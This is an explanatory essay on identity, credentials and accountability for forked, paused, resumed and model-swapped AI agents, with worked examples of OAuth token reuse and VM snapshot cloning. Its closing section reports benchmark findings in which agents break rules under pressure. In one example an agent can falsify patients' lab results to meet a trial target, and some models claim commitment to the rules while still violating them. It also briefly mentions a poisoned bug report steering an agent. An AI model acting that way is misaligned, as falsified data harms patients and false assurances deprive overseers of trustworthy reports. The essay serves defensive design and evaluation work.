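The smallest kind of copy contains only the conversation and the agent's memory (the notes it keeps for later). On GitHub, the developer cpfiffer (2025) proposed a `letta fork` command that lets an agent clone itself to work on several things at once. The clone gets its parent's model, tools, memory and settings. Unless the user asks for an isolated clone, the parent and clone share one memory, so a secret or malicious instruction that reaches one can reach the other. cpfiffer called the feature "very speculative" and meant it for experiments.

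A copy like this shouldn't contain a private key, but it can still contain a password that somebody pasted into the chat or that the agent found in a file and wrote down.

A platform can also copy an agent by saving its program's state, the data it is using, to a file and starting new processes from that file. The saved state includes half-finished steps, and any keys and tokens the program kept among that data. *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing* (Artis, 2026) reports that saved agent state has already leaked secrets through a publicly listed software flaw, CVE-2025-68664, and gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10. To limit the damage, the paper proposes that saved state contain only a token with less than five minutes left before it expires, although the default token lifetime in the same design is five to ten minutes.

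The largest kind of copy is of a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Firecracker, open-source software from AWS, runs small virtual machines and can save a snapshot of one to disk, including everything in its memory. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, wrote that clones from the same snapshot share even the values in their processors' registers, and that being too alike can cause problems.

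| | Conversation and memory | Saved program state | Whole virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private key | Only if it appears in the text or settings | If the program kept it in the saved data | Yes, unless the key was outside the machine |
| Access and refresh tokens | Only if they appear in the text or settings | If the program kept them in the saved data | Yes |
| State of the random-number generator | No | Sometimes | Yes |
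| Counters, such as money spent | Only if the agent made a note of them | If the program kept them in the saved data | Yes |
| Open connections | No | Usually not, so the program has to reconnect | Each copy has a record of the same connection |

Two copies of an agent can't normally share one connection. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) explains that common network protocols assume a single client with a single identity. The copies have to reconnect, and if both have the password in memory, both can log in.

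### Why both copies pass the key check

Key binding stops a thief who has copied a token but not the key that goes with it. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the IETF's security guidance for OAuth, describes a bound token as one whose sender has to demonstrate knowledge of a secret, here the key. Forking a program or a virtual machine can copy both the token and the key. A1 and A2 can then both sign requests with the right key, so both pass the service's signature check.

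Both tokens name A, so the service's log shows one agent making all the requests. An investigator might see that agent rewriting the rounding function and, in the same second, changing how the database stores amounts.

Under McGuinness's profile, A1 and A2 can't get new tokens by reusing the attester's signed statement that A sent. But they don't need a statement to use A's access token or to renew it with a refresh token.

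### A renewal that looks like theft

Many authorization servers make refresh tokens single-use. Each time a client renews, it gets a new access token and a new refresh token, and the old refresh token stops working. Suppose Ines's authorization server does this and the platform copies A's tokens along with its state:

- At 4:40, A gets an access token that lasts 30 minutes, and a refresh token, R1.
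- At 5:00, the platform forks A. A1 and A2 both have the access token and R1.
- At 5:08, A1 exchanges R1 for a new access token that lasts until 5:38, and a new refresh token, R2.
- At 5:09, A2 tries to renew with R1. The server refuses, because R1 has already been used, and revokes R2.
- At 5:10, the original access token expires, and A2 can no longer reach the database.
- At 5:38, A1's access token expires too, and R2 doesn't work.

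Both copies have lost their access even though nobody attacked anything, and Ines has to approve the assistant again. The same would have happened if A2 had renewed first.

The server is following the guidance. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that when somebody presents a used refresh token, the server can't tell whether the sender is an attacker or the legitimate client, so it revokes the active refresh token. This stops an attack but forces the legitimate client to get a fresh approval. That is reasonable when there should be only one client, but after a fork there are two legitimate clients, and their requests look the same as a theft.

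Some servers go further. Django OAuth Toolkit's *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice* describes a web library that makes refresh tokens single-use by default and can be set to revoke the whole family of tokens when one is reused. *Refresh token contract*, from a small payments project called oid4pay, specifies that the server also revokes the access token and the permission from which all the tokens came, then alerts whoever is on call. Under that policy, A1 could lose access at 5:09, perhaps halfway through a change. A company that forks agents all day would also get frequent false alarms, and its staff might start ignoring them.

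The guidance requires single-use refresh tokens only for public clients, which can't keep a login secret of their own, such as an assistant on Ines's laptop. Even for these, the server may bind the tokens to a key instead. With single-use tokens, the server treats a harmless fork as a theft. If the server only binds the tokens, A1 and A2 can both renew with R1 for as long as it lasts, and the server detects neither the fork nor a real theft in which somebody copied the whole snapshot.

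The platform can avoid the problem by keeping the refresh token out of the agents. One component of the platform would renew access and give each copy a short-lived access token, so the copies would never compete to use R1.

### Earlier evidence from virtual machines

Security researchers found a version of this problem in virtual machines long before AI agents. For *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010), Ristenpart and Yilek started virtual machines more than once from the same snapshot and examined the random numbers the machines used. Encryption depends on those numbers being new each time. But programs often collect randomness in advance and store it in memory, so a snapshot can capture numbers that the program hasn't used yet.

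Researchers opened a browser, took a snapshot of the machine, visited a secure website, then went back to the snapshot and visited a different website. Firefox used the same secret for both connections in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux, so either website could have worked out how to decrypt the user's traffic with the other. Firefox used mouse movements as a source of randomness, and the problem went away if the user first moved the mouse enough to generate 100 events. A machine that runs an AI agent would usually lack this source of randomness because nobody is moving a mouse.

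The server tests had worse consequences, because anyone who has a server's private key can impersonate the server. The researchers used Apache, a popular web server, with a type of signature that reveals the private key if the server signs two different messages with the same random number. They ran sets of five restarts and compared all ten pairs in each set. On VirtualBox, all ten pairs contained a repeat that would have exposed the key. On VMware, between zero and six pairs did, depending on whether the clock was synchronized and whether the researchers had restarted the physical machine. These were small tests of software that is now very old, but they showed that the attack worked in practice.

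Asking the operating system for new random numbers didn't always help, because the snapshot had also copied the system's random number generator. A follow-up study, *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014), found cases in which Linux produced the same sequence each time it resumed from a given snapshot.

One remedy for a forked agent is for the platform to tell both copies, A1 and A2, to replace A's key. But if both generate the new key from the same copied state, they can end up with the same new key.

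### Telling a machine that it has been copied

Cloud companies have a strong reason to keep cloning machines. According to Brooker and colleagues, starting a program from scratch on AWS's Lambda service can take up to 60 seconds, while Firecracker can restore a snapshot in as little as 4 milliseconds. The copies are also identical by design. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper about faster restores, notes that a snapshot shared by many machines must not change, so that each one starts in the same state.

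In 2012, Microsoft introduced a way for software to detect that its virtual machine has been copied. Each machine has a generation identifier, a random number that changes when somebody clones the machine or restores it from a snapshot. Programs can check the number and replace anything that ought to be unique. Firecracker now has the same feature. When it restores a machine, it writes a new 16-byte identifier into the machine's memory and notifies the operating system, as *Entropy for Clones* and related Firecracker documents explain. Linux has supported the identifier since version 5.18, according to Firecracker's changelog, and uses it to refresh its random-number generator, after which two clones get different random numbers.

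Programs that keep their own supply of random numbers don't benefit automatically. In the talk *#snapsafe* (2022), Chalios, another AWS engineer, warned that random number generators outside the Linux kernel, and identifiers that programs had already created, were still identical after cloning. According to the slides for *#snapsafety* (2024), a later AWS talk at FOSDEM, one reason is that encryption libraries such as OpenSSL run no background routine that could receive the notification.

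Copies can also send different requests with the same ID. Suppose A creates an ID for a request to correct an invoice, and the platform takes the snapshot before A sends the request. A1 and A2 then both send requests with that ID. Many services treat a repeated ID as an accidental retry and carry out the request only once, so if the copies chose different corrections, one would be lost without an error. Brooker and colleagues acknowledge that none of the mechanisms they examined can fully prevent this kind of reuse. They recommend blocking a restored machine from making connections or changing stored data until its programs have adjusted to the restore.

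A generation identifier also does not erase secrets. A1's machine may detect that it is a copy, but A1's private key is still in its memory. Brooker and colleagues proposed a separate feature that lets a program mark parts of its memory for the operating system to erase before a snapshot. The program can then fetch its secrets again from a key service when it restarts.

### What AWS asks developers to do

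AWS Lambda MicroVMs runs a customer's program in small virtual machines that all start from one snapshot. AWS's *Working with snapshots* (August 2026 copy) explains that the snapshot contains the memory of every running process, the files on disk and any open connections. If the program creates an ID or a secret while AWS is building the image, every machine started from that image has the same one.

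AWS provides some protection, including a patched version of OpenSSL that works safely with snapshots, but leaves the rest to the customer. Developers should create secrets only after a machine has started, and use the `/run` hook, code that runs at launch, to reset anything unique that the program created earlier. If the developers at Ines's company forget and load a database password during the build, every copy of the coding assistant will have it.

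AWS takes this snapshot before any user has given the agent work, so the copies may share the company's secrets but shouldn't have a user's tokens. The fork in Ines's job came mid-task, when A already had her permission to change invoices. The same precautions would help, but the `/run` hook would also have to find and remove everything A had collected during the afternoon.

### Three remedies

A company can keep private keys in a separate device or service that signs messages but never releases the key. Snapshots then don't contain the key, so someone who steals a snapshot doesn't get it. The signing service still has to determine whose messages to sign. If it recognizes A by a password in A's memory, it will also sign for A1 and A2. A better approach is to check which process or machine sent the request, as SPIRE's helper does, and to have different rules for the two copies. Brooker and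 colleagues consider external keys a good choice in many cases, but point out that some applications need faster access to their keys and that a lot of existing software would have to change.

A stricter version ties the agent's identity to physical hardware. In *Agent Identity Registry System*, an individual IETF draft from October, Drake (2026) proposes a global register with several levels of assurance. The two highest levels require a separate physical security device, certified by its manufacturer, for each identity. Somebody who copied A's files to another machine couldn't take its identity along. But two copies on the original machine might both be able to use its device, and a company that wanted separate top-level identities for 1,000 forks would need 1,000 devices. Drake also proposes a software-only level, which wouldn't require devices but wouldn't stop somebody from copying an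 identity to another machine. The top levels seem better suited to an agent that runs for years in one place than to A2, which existed for part of an evening.

The platform could instead give every copy a new identity when it restores it. It would start A1 and A2 with no network access, delete A's key and tokens, reseed the random-number generators, and give each copy its own name, key and statement before letting it connect. This suits short-lived agents, but the new identities need permissions. Under McGuinness's profile, neither copy could use R1 without A's key. He rejected letting an instance move its refresh token to a new key by presenting a new statement, because a compromised attester could then help a thief use stolen refresh tokens. A1 and A2 could perhaps exchange A's access token for tokens of their own, as a sub-agent does, if they did so before it expires at 5:10. The exchange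 would also record A as the agent they came from.

New identities also don't remove secrets the platform has no record of, such as a password in the conversation. And they depend on the platform recognizing a restore as a fork. Artis, for example, lets long-running agents recover from a crash without getting a full new set of credentials. If a platform used that recovery process to start two copies from one snapshot, both might have the same identity.

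The last remedy is a generation number that goes up each time the platform restores an agent. The authorization server rejects requests with a number older than the one it has on record, which would catch somebody who secretly restarted yesterday's snapshot. Microsoft's identifier wouldn't work for this purpose because it is random, so the server couldn't tell which of two values was newer. Something outside the copies has to assign the numbers, because if A is in generation 3 and A1 and A2 each add one, both will claim to be generation 4. If A1 gets 4 and A2 gets 5, the server will reject A1's requests once it records generation 5. Like single-use refresh tokens, generation numbers are good at making sure that only one copy continues, so they don't suit Ines's platform when it wants two.

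### Which copy keeps the name?

Technical measures can give A1 and A2 separate keys, but somebody still has to decide what to call the two agents. Suppose Ines had let A spend $500 on rented computers for testing, and A had spent $200 by the time of the fork.

| | Both keep A's name | Only A1 keeps it | Neither keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Both can use A's permissions at once | A1 carries on, and A2 needs its own | Both need their own |
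| The $500 limit, if the service counts by name | They share the remaining $300 | A1 has $300 left, and A2 may get a new limit | Each may get a new limit |
| Blame | The log can't show which copy acted | A2's actions are separate, but A1's run together with A's | The log separates all three |

Sharing the name is convenient and preserves the spending limit, as long as the service tracks the spending. If each agent keeps its own count, the fork copies that count, so A1 and A2 would each calculate that they had $300 left, and the job could cost $800. If neither keeps the name and each gets a new $500 limit, the total could reach $1,200. The limit should therefore apply to Ines's session, which stays the same whatever the copies are called. A shared name has other drawbacks. Both copies would benefit from any reputation A had earned, and anyone counting agents by name would count the two as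 one.

One-time approvals are harder to handle. If Ines approved a single refund just before the fork, both copies remember the approval and may both try to pay the customer. New names don't prevent this, and neither does copying only the conversation. The payment service has to keep its own record of the approval and mark it as used after the first refund.

Letting one copy keep the name makes most sense if the original never stopped. With `letta fork`, the parent can continue under its name while the clone gets a new one. In Ines's job, A ended and the platform started A1 and A2 from the same snapshot, so choosing either as the "real" A would be arbitrary. It could also mislead an investigator. If A2 did something harmful because of the poisoned bug report, the investigator could miss the cause, since A2's own log would begin at five o'clock, after A had read the report.

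McGuinness's July draft has no explicit rule for forks. It requires each instance to have a unique identifier and forbids the attester from reassigning an identifier that is still in use or still relevant to an audit. These rules prevent A1 and A2 from sharing an identifier only if they count as two instances. The draft defines "instance" so loosely that the platform can decide whether they do, so a platform could choose any column of the table and still follow the draft.

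Other projects have made more definite choices, though they don't all mean the same thing by "fork". AIdent's *Agent Fork Identity*, from a small identity project, recommends that a fork get a new key and registration, with the registration linked to the original. But AIdent mainly covers major updates to an agent, which don't necessarily leave two copies running. *Agent Identity Fork* (2026), a preprint from a project called ClawSouls, uses "fork" for several sessions that start from the same personality description and then develop different memories and preferences. *An Agent-Channel Frame for Identity-Keyed Fan-Out Delivery to Concurrent Sessions* (Morrison, 2026), an individual IETF draft from May, describes how several sessions of one identity can exchange messages. That is close to letting every copy keep the name, but the draft is about delivering messages, and a shared address doesn't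 have to mean shared permissions.

For a fork like the one in Ines's job, the platform should probably retire A's instance name and give A1 and A2 new ones, each linked to A and to the snapshot. Both copies would keep the deployment and session names, so the company's rules and Ines's spending limit would still apply. The platform would also have to decide what happens to anything addressed to A. It can send the test writer's result to both copies, since both fixes need testing, but it should send a payment approval to only one.

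## Is an agent that was paused, resumed or moved still the same agent?

When Ines goes home on Tuesday, the platform saves A1's state to a file and shuts A1 down. On Wednesday it loads the file on another machine. A2 has already ended and the platform loads the file only once, so only one running agent could be A1. The deployment also uses a newer model on Wednesday, but that is a separate problem, so suppose for now that the model is unchanged. Even in this simple case, four things may or may not continue.

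| | What it means for this to continue | What happens overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Services and logs use the same identifier | It continues if the attester assigns it again |
| Key | The agent signs with the same private key | The platform replaces it when it moves the agent |
| Memory | The agent starts from the state in which it stopped | It continues if the platform loads the right file and nobody has altered it |
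| Authority | The agent may still do what Ines allowed | It continues only if the authorization server issues new tokens |

Any of these can continue without the others. If the file is damaged and the platform starts a blank process under A1's name, services still treat it as the same agent, but it has no record of the bug it is supposed to fix. If somebody loads the file under a new name, the new agent has A1's plan but none of its permissions. A service that limits requests needs only the name to continue, but Ines approved a plan, so she needs the memory to continue too.

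### Overnight on a different machine

Suppose the company's authorization server follows McGuinness's profile for AI agents, and A1 has a 30-minute access token and a refresh token when it stops.

1. At 6:00 on Tuesday evening, the platform saves A1's memory without its private key, deletes the key and shuts A1 down.
2. By 6:30, the access token has expired.
3. At 9:00 on Wednesday, Ines approves the fix. The platform loads the file on a second machine and creates a new key.
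4. The attester checks the new process and signs a statement that contains A1's old identifier and the new key's fingerprint.
5. A1 tries to use its refresh token. The server refuses, because the token works only with Tuesday's key.
6. A1 obtains a new grant, which means it applies for access again with evidence of Ines's permission. The new access token names both Ines and A1.

The refusal in step 5 follows from McGuinness's rule against moving refresh tokens to new keys, which also affects forked agents. The rule applies even though the attester has just confirmed that this is the same instance with a new key, and McGuinness agrees that the new statement could prove this. Without the rule, a thief who had stolen A1's refresh token and taken over the attester could use the token by getting a statement that linked A1's name to the thief's own key. The rule means the thief also needs Tuesday's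 private key. Nor could the thief get a new grant in Ines's name with a false statement alone, because that requires evidence of her permission. The protection is weaker if the platform creates its agents' keys and keeps copies, since one break-in could then expose everything.

McGuinness puts the overhead at one extra round trip to the server. That is about right for a mid-afternoon move, when A1 still has a working access token to exchange. After a night's pause, the overhead could be greater, depending on how A1 gets its new grant. The grant types below come from McGuinness's Client Instance Assertion draft, as published by the IETF (2026).

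| Way to get new access | What A1 needs on Wednesday | Whom the token names |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange an existing token | A token that hasn't expired, which A1 no longer has | Ines, with A1 acting for her |
| Ask the user | Ines, to go through the approval process | Ines, with A1 acting for her |
| Present a signed statement about the user | A login system that the server trusts to vouch for Ines | Ines, with A1 acting for her |
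| Apply in the agent's own right | Permission that the company has given the assistant itself | A1 alone |

Ines is at her desk on Wednesday morning, so asking her is easy. At three in the morning it would be harder, and a platform might let A1 apply for a token in its own right. The fix could then go through, but the token would no longer show that A1 was working for Ines. The draft requires the server to use the type of grant to decide whether a user belongs in the token. The server must not decide this by comparing names, because an attacker might then be able to make it leave the user out.

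The platform could avoid the problem by keeping A1's key in a separate signing service, so that the key survives the move. But under the same draft, a refresh token lapses when its instance ends, and no successor can inherit it. This rule keeps the agent's name the same in every token that comes from one approval, as auditors expect, but companies that want work to pass from one instance to the next have to arrange it some other way. Whether A1 ended on Tuesday evening depends on what counts as an instance, which McGuinness's profile allows to be either a session or a running process. If A1 is the session, it was only paused and can use the token again, but if it is the process, it ended at six o'clock and the token lapsed. McGuinness has since replaced this draft, so the rule may change.

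An agent can lose its refresh token this way without moving. SPIFFE credentials typically last only a few minutes, and if a platform ties refresh tokens to the keys behind those credentials, the tokens stop working each time the keys change. The IETF text recommends using a key that lasts longer than the credential.

### Finding the right saved state

Agent frameworks can save checkpoints, which are snapshots taken routinely as the agent works. Durable-execution systems, which let a long job continue after a crash, can save them too. One session may therefore have dozens of checkpoints, and the platform needs more than the session's name to determine which one to load.

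Suppose the platform saved A1 at 5:40, before it corrected a test invoice, and again at 5:55, after the correction. Both checkpoints belong to Ines's session. If the platform loads the earlier one on Wednesday, the agent will have the right name but will correct the invoice a second time. To resume reliably, the platform needs a name for the session, a name for each checkpoint and a record of which checkpoint is the latest. Naming each attempt to run the job also helps an investigator tell Tuesday's process from Wednesday's.

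Even the latest checkpoint can be out of date. If the machine fails after A1 sends a correction but before the platform saves again, the resumed agent won't remember sending the correction and will send it again. If A1 had created an ID for the request before the checkpoint, both requests will carry that ID. A repeated ID can block a legitimate change from a forked agent, but here it prevents a duplicate correction. If the resumed agent creates a new ID instead, the customer may get two credits.

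None of these names proves what is in the file. Someone with access to the storage could edit A1's plan overnight, and on Wednesday the attester would still find a genuine process of Ines's platform. To detect this, the platform could compute a fingerprint of the file when it shuts A1 down, store the fingerprint somewhere else, and check the file against it before loading. Ines's approval should also include a fingerprint of the plan she read, because otherwise A1 could carry out a different plan from the one she approved.

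### Names that outlast keys and machines

*SoulAuth* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each long-lived agent a permanent identity record. The agent's keys, logins, client registrations and running processes are attached to that record, and any of them can change without creating a new agent. A retired agent's identifier may not be reused for another agent, much as in McGuinness's draft.

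SoulAuth distinguishes whether an agent is still the same agent from whether services should still trust it. After a move, the agent keeps its identity and its past actions are still its own, but services have to decide again whether to rely on its earlier login. The paper also warns that restoring old data must not restore lapsed permissions. Suppose Ines's manager withdraws the assistant's access to live invoices at eight on Tuesday evening, but A1's file still lists that access. On Wednesday the billing service has to check the current rules and ignore the file's outdated record.

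Under the rule that a new key doesn't make a new agent, an attacker who adds their own key to A1's record can act as A1 without stealing a key. Every signature will be valid, and the attacker's actions will be logged as A1's. Wang and colleagues treat this as a separate threat from theft. A company that adopts lasting names therefore has to control who can add keys as carefully as it protects the keys. In McGuinness's design, the attester has that power.

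The team built SoulAuth as open-source software and tested version 0.1.0. It passed 188 unit tests, 355 integration assertions and 61 checks of whether the software follows its own design, but did not meet nine other design checks. Agents could change keys without losing their identity. Some log entries still pointed to a record designed for human users instead of the permanent identity, which matters because the system is meant to keep an accurate history. Wang and colleagues call the result "partial conformance". The tests compare the software with its own rules, and the team doesn't claim that they prove the whole system secure.

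SoulAuth deliberately leaves memory out. It can record that Tuesday's and Wednesday's actions belong to one agent, but not whether that agent remembers or behaves the same. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a design by Zhao and Zhao, in which the lasting parts of an agent are its identity, its memory and a versioned body of software, while the model and the host machine are replaceable. The blank process that starts under A1's name would probably count as A1 under SoulAuth but not under Zhao and Zhao's design, because it lacks A1's memory.

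The Agent Identity URI Scheme, which Wang and colleagues also describe, gives an agent a name that begins with `agent://` and doesn't depend on where the agent is on the network, so others can still refer to it after it moves to another provider or organization. Google's agent identities, by contrast, include the location. A name without a location must be linked to the agent's current address. Anyone who can change that link can send A1's messages to another program, so the link needs the same protection as the list of keys.

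### Checking an agent's state at the time of contact

A service can learn little about an agent's present condition from a lasting name. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a check when two agents interact.

In their system, each agent has a decentralized identifier, a name with a public record (here on a blockchain) that lists the keys the agent may use. The agent can change its keys and keep its name, but only someone with a key already on the list can change the record. In the overnight example, the platform would have to add Wednesday's key before it deleted Tuesday's, or keep a spare key for the purpose. An attester of the kind McGuinness describes could just sign a new statement.

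Xu and colleagues argue that a genuine agent can still misrepresent itself. They cite the security company Trustwave's analysis of A2A, a protocol that agents use to work together. Agents advertise their abilities on a public "card", and a malicious agent can exploit this to attract most of the work without faking its identity. A resumed agent could mislead others by accident if, for example, its card still lists a database connection that its new machine doesn't have.

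In AgentDID, the other party sends the agent a challenge before they start work together. The agent replies with signed credentials and evidence of its current condition, such as its context or workload. It must include a new random number from the challenge in what it signs, so it can't reuse old credentials without signing them again.

Xu and colleagues implemented the system and tested it on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. They measured credential size, speed and fees, and reported delays of seconds. Those measurements help show whether the check is practical. It is harder to tell whether the evidence is true, and they assume that an attacker may control an agent and make it report a false state. For A1, a challenge might reveal a missing connection or an outdated context. It seems less suited to catching a one-line change made to the plan overnight, which a fingerprint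 of the file would catch directly.

### Authority after the user logs out

Ines's login ends when she goes home, but the session, the piece of work she started, continues. Her company needs a rule for what happens to the permissions A1 still holds. They can expire, pass to somebody else or be suspended until someone approves them again.

An overnight pause barely tests the rule, because Ines comes back and approves the fix. Suppose she had left on Tuesday for a two-week holiday. If A1's permissions expired when she logged out, A1 couldn't damage the invoices while she was away, but nobody would fix them either. If the permissions passed to her colleague Omar, the work could continue. Omar would have to agree, and new tokens would need to name him, or the log would show Ines authorizing changes while she was on holiday. Requiring renewed approval is the most flexible choice. A1 could keep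 reading code and preparing the fix, then ask whoever was in charge that week before touching a live invoice. That seems the best default for an agent that can do damage, provided that somebody reads the requests.

A new grant doesn't necessarily mean that a person has reconsidered the task. In McGuinness's example, Alice's consent covers the whole assistant, not just one instance of it, so a server might issue new tokens based on consent she gave weeks ago for a different job. For live invoices, the company would need an approval that names the change.

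Permissions can also remain valid after the agent that received them has ended. According to the IETF text, when a server renews a token without a new statement from the attester, the token may name an outdated model and an instance that ended long before.

*Mission bound oauth profile* proposes tying permission to the task. The client describes what it intends to do, and the authorization server checks the description and records the approved version as a "Mission". The server then links every new token, renewal and exchange to that record. Ines's Mission could be to correct the one-cent error, and it could stay open overnight until the fix was in place, however many times A1 changed keys or machines. This suits paused work better than a time limit does, because nobody on Tuesday knows how long the approval will take. But somebody has to decide when a Mission is finished, and one as vague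 as "look after billing" might never close.

### How long A1 should keep its name

The main argument for a long-lived name is that interruptions shouldn't erase an agent's record. If an agent got a new name at every restart, its request limits would reset each time, as they would at every change of key if the name were computed from the key. New names would also make it harder to help the customer who complains on Thursday, because the investigator would have to connect Tuesday's plan with Wednesday's change before explaining either. Xu and colleagues also want a stable name so that agents moving between platforms can be recognized by parties that have never dealt with them.

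The main argument against a permanent identity is that it makes a user's activity linkable across tasks. McGuinness recommends that an instance last no longer than its task or session, and warns against identifiers that become lasting pseudonyms for the user. If the company kept the name A1 for every job that Ines gave the assistant over a year, the code host and the logging service would each have a year's record of one person's work. Even Wang and colleagues, who argue for permanent identities, don't want one for every agent. A program that handles a single request for another application may need no identity of its own.

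These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a pause does not end a task. A1 should keep its name on Wednesday but get a new key and new tokens, and the platform should check its memory against the fingerprint. Once the fix is in place, the company can retire the name and never reuse it. The agent that reconciles accounts every night could keep one deployment name for years and get a new instance name for each run.

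A personal assistant that remembers its user for years fits this scheme less well. It has no final task after which to retire its name, and the name identifies one person. Changing the name every day wouldn't protect that person much if the assistant kept mentioning the same home address and medical condition. Using a different identifier with each service (a pairwise identifier) would protect them more, and each service could still recognize the assistant when it came back.

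## Should identity and reputation survive a change of the underlying model?

On Wednesday morning the platform loads A1's saved state into a deployment that has switched to a newer model. The agent still has its name, its memory and Ines's approval, but a different model now decides what it does next. If a customer complains on Thursday about a wrong invoice, the company is as responsible as it would have been with the old model, because it chose the upgrade and Ines approved the fix. But the assistant's good results last month may not predict how it will handle the next bug.

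An agent's identity establishes who is accountable for what has already happened. That accountability belongs to the operator, and identity should survive any change of software so that a company can't escape a complaint by installing an update. People use an agent's reputation to predict its behavior from its past record, but the agent may behave differently with a new model.

### Keep the record, reset it or split it

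*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should survive a change of model. A personal agent may move from a laptop to a server and get a new model, and its user will still treat it as the same agent. As in Zhao and Zhao's design, the agent's identity, memory and code persist, while the model is replaceable. This continuity makes sense for a user whose assistant still remembers a half-finished tax return, but it gives a stranger less reason to trust the agent. The paper treats how faithfully an agent acts out its identity as a separate question. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) proposes a benchmark for this, keeping the agent's declared identity fixed and varying the model.

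At the other extreme, Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that puts a fingerprint of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's public identity record, so any modification to the model invalidates the identity. Nobody could quietly swap models under an established name. But a small security patch might also end the agent's identity, and Thursday's investigator would then find two agents with no link between them. Many companies also rent their models over the internet and never see the parameters, so they couldn't compute the fingerprint themselves.

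The remaining option is to keep the agent's name but label each result in its record with the version of the model that produced it. Anyone deciding whether to trust the agent can then give less weight to results from older versions. How much less depends on how much the agent's behavior changes when a company replaces only the model.

### Experiments that replace only the model

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) the same role, rules and written memories, then tested whether they would break the rules under pressure. The team used 96 variations on 12 scenarios, each set in a different regulated field. In each run, the agent said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, chose an action, and then responded to a challenge to its choice. Another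 model judged the answers from all 5,760 runs.

With the shared memories, Gemma followed the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Replacing Gemma with GLM would therefore raise the rate of rule-breaking from 2.9% to 6.2%. Swapping GLM and DeepSeek made no detectable difference. The gap of about 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek is less certain, because its 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 5.3 points and the team didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Restarting the same model changed the result by less than one point.

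An operator couldn't have discovered any of this by asking the agents, because all three models expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run. The shared persona and memories significantly changed only Gemma's rate, which was the lowest of the three without them and the highest with them. No model's rate changed significantly with an added note that the agent's infrastructure had changed but its values hadn't. The same files had different effects on different models, which is a problem for the idea that an agent's files carry its identity.

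An agent's history can also pass on the old model's habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had agents work through series of linked tasks in shopping, travel planning and web search, and replaced the model partway through. When the small model Qwen3.5-4B took over a shopping job from the larger Qwen3.5-27B, it scored about 35 percentage points higher on the remaining tasks than when it had done the whole job itself. It had picked up habits such as writing more detailed search queries. When the larger model inherited the small model's history, it was less likely to mention the budget or check its work, and its scores fell.

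Part of the effect came from the quality of the earlier work, but the pattern remained among runs with the same earlier successes and failures. Replacing the history with a summary raised the larger model's average score across the three kinds of task from 23.7 to 29.9, but lowered the small model's from 28.6 to 14.7. Wednesday's agent is a new model working from an old model's notes, so neither A1's old record nor the new model's test results would fully predict how it performs.

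The format of those notes matters too. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026), by Goyal and Ray, compared four memory formats in a single upgrade. According to Kang and colleagues' summary, records in a fixed format transferred reliably, but with compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy shifted by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the swap.

A newer model isn't necessarily safer. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested 12 models and nine of their predecessors in 40 scenarios where an agent could reach a target by breaking a rule. In one, an agent had to recruit at least 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 were eligible, and it could edit the patients' lab results. The rate of serious misconduct ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok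 4.20. The rate rose from one generation to the next in four product families and fell in five.

A good record of finishing tasks doesn't rule out unsafe behavior. In *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workplaces, Anthropic's Opus model had the highest success rate, 63%, but also tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions, 23%. GPT-5.4 succeeded less often, at 53%, and took unsafe actions in 7% of the safety tests. A company choosing between these two as a replacement model by success rate alone would have picked the one that took unsafe actions more often.

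Even a better model can break things that used to work. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers the simpler job of grading search results. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1, but it misgraded 5.7% of the items that the older version had graded correctly. *MuninAI* (2026) cites tests in which a frontier model modestly improved a general-purpose agent but made several specialized agents worse. Its own research system needed changes before it could run a model from a different family, because of two faults in how the software read the model's output.

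### A record of 98 successes in 100 tasks

Suppose an agent has succeeded at 98 of 100 tasks when its operator changes the model, and it then fails every second task. Its estimated success rate depends on how much weight the old record gets. At one-tenth weight, the old record counts as 9.8 successes in 10 tasks.

| | Old record kept | Old record at one-tenth weight | Old record dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
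| Just after the change | 98% | 98% | No estimate |
| After 2 tasks, 1 of them a failure | 97.1% | 90.0% | 50% |
| After 4 tasks, 2 of them failures | 96.2% | 84.3% | 50% |
| After 10 tasks, 5 of them failures | 93.6% (103 of 110) | 74.0% (14.8 of 20) | 50% (5 of 10) |

A customer who hires only agents with an estimate of at least 90% would stop using this one after two tasks if the register dropped the old record, and after four if it gave that record one-tenth weight. If the register kept the full record, the customer would continue until the 22nd task, by which time the agent would have failed 11 times.

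But an estimate that responds quickly can also drop too far after bad luck. If the new model is just as good as the old one and happens to fail its first task, the estimate is still 97.0% with the full old record and 89.1% with that record at one-tenth weight, but it is zero without the old record.

The old record is also a useful baseline for new results. If the agent still succeeded 98% of the time, and the new tasks were no harder than the old ones, the chance of five or more failures in ten tasks would be less than one in a million, and the chance of two or more would be about 1.6%. An operator that compares new results with the old rate can therefore raise an alarm long before the combined average falls very far. This is a good reason to keep old results even if they no longer count toward the agent's score.

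The one-tenth weight is arbitrary. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a change from GLM to DeepSeek would have justified a higher weight than a change from Gemma to GLM. A company can get better evidence by testing the new model before it goes live. *MuninAI* recommends rerunning the full set of tests after every upgrade, which takes one night for its own system. Ines's company could give the new model 50 old bug reports and compare its fixes with the ones that worked. Kang and colleagues would also put the agent under some pressure to break the rules, and would judge it by what it did.

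### Which model does a token name?

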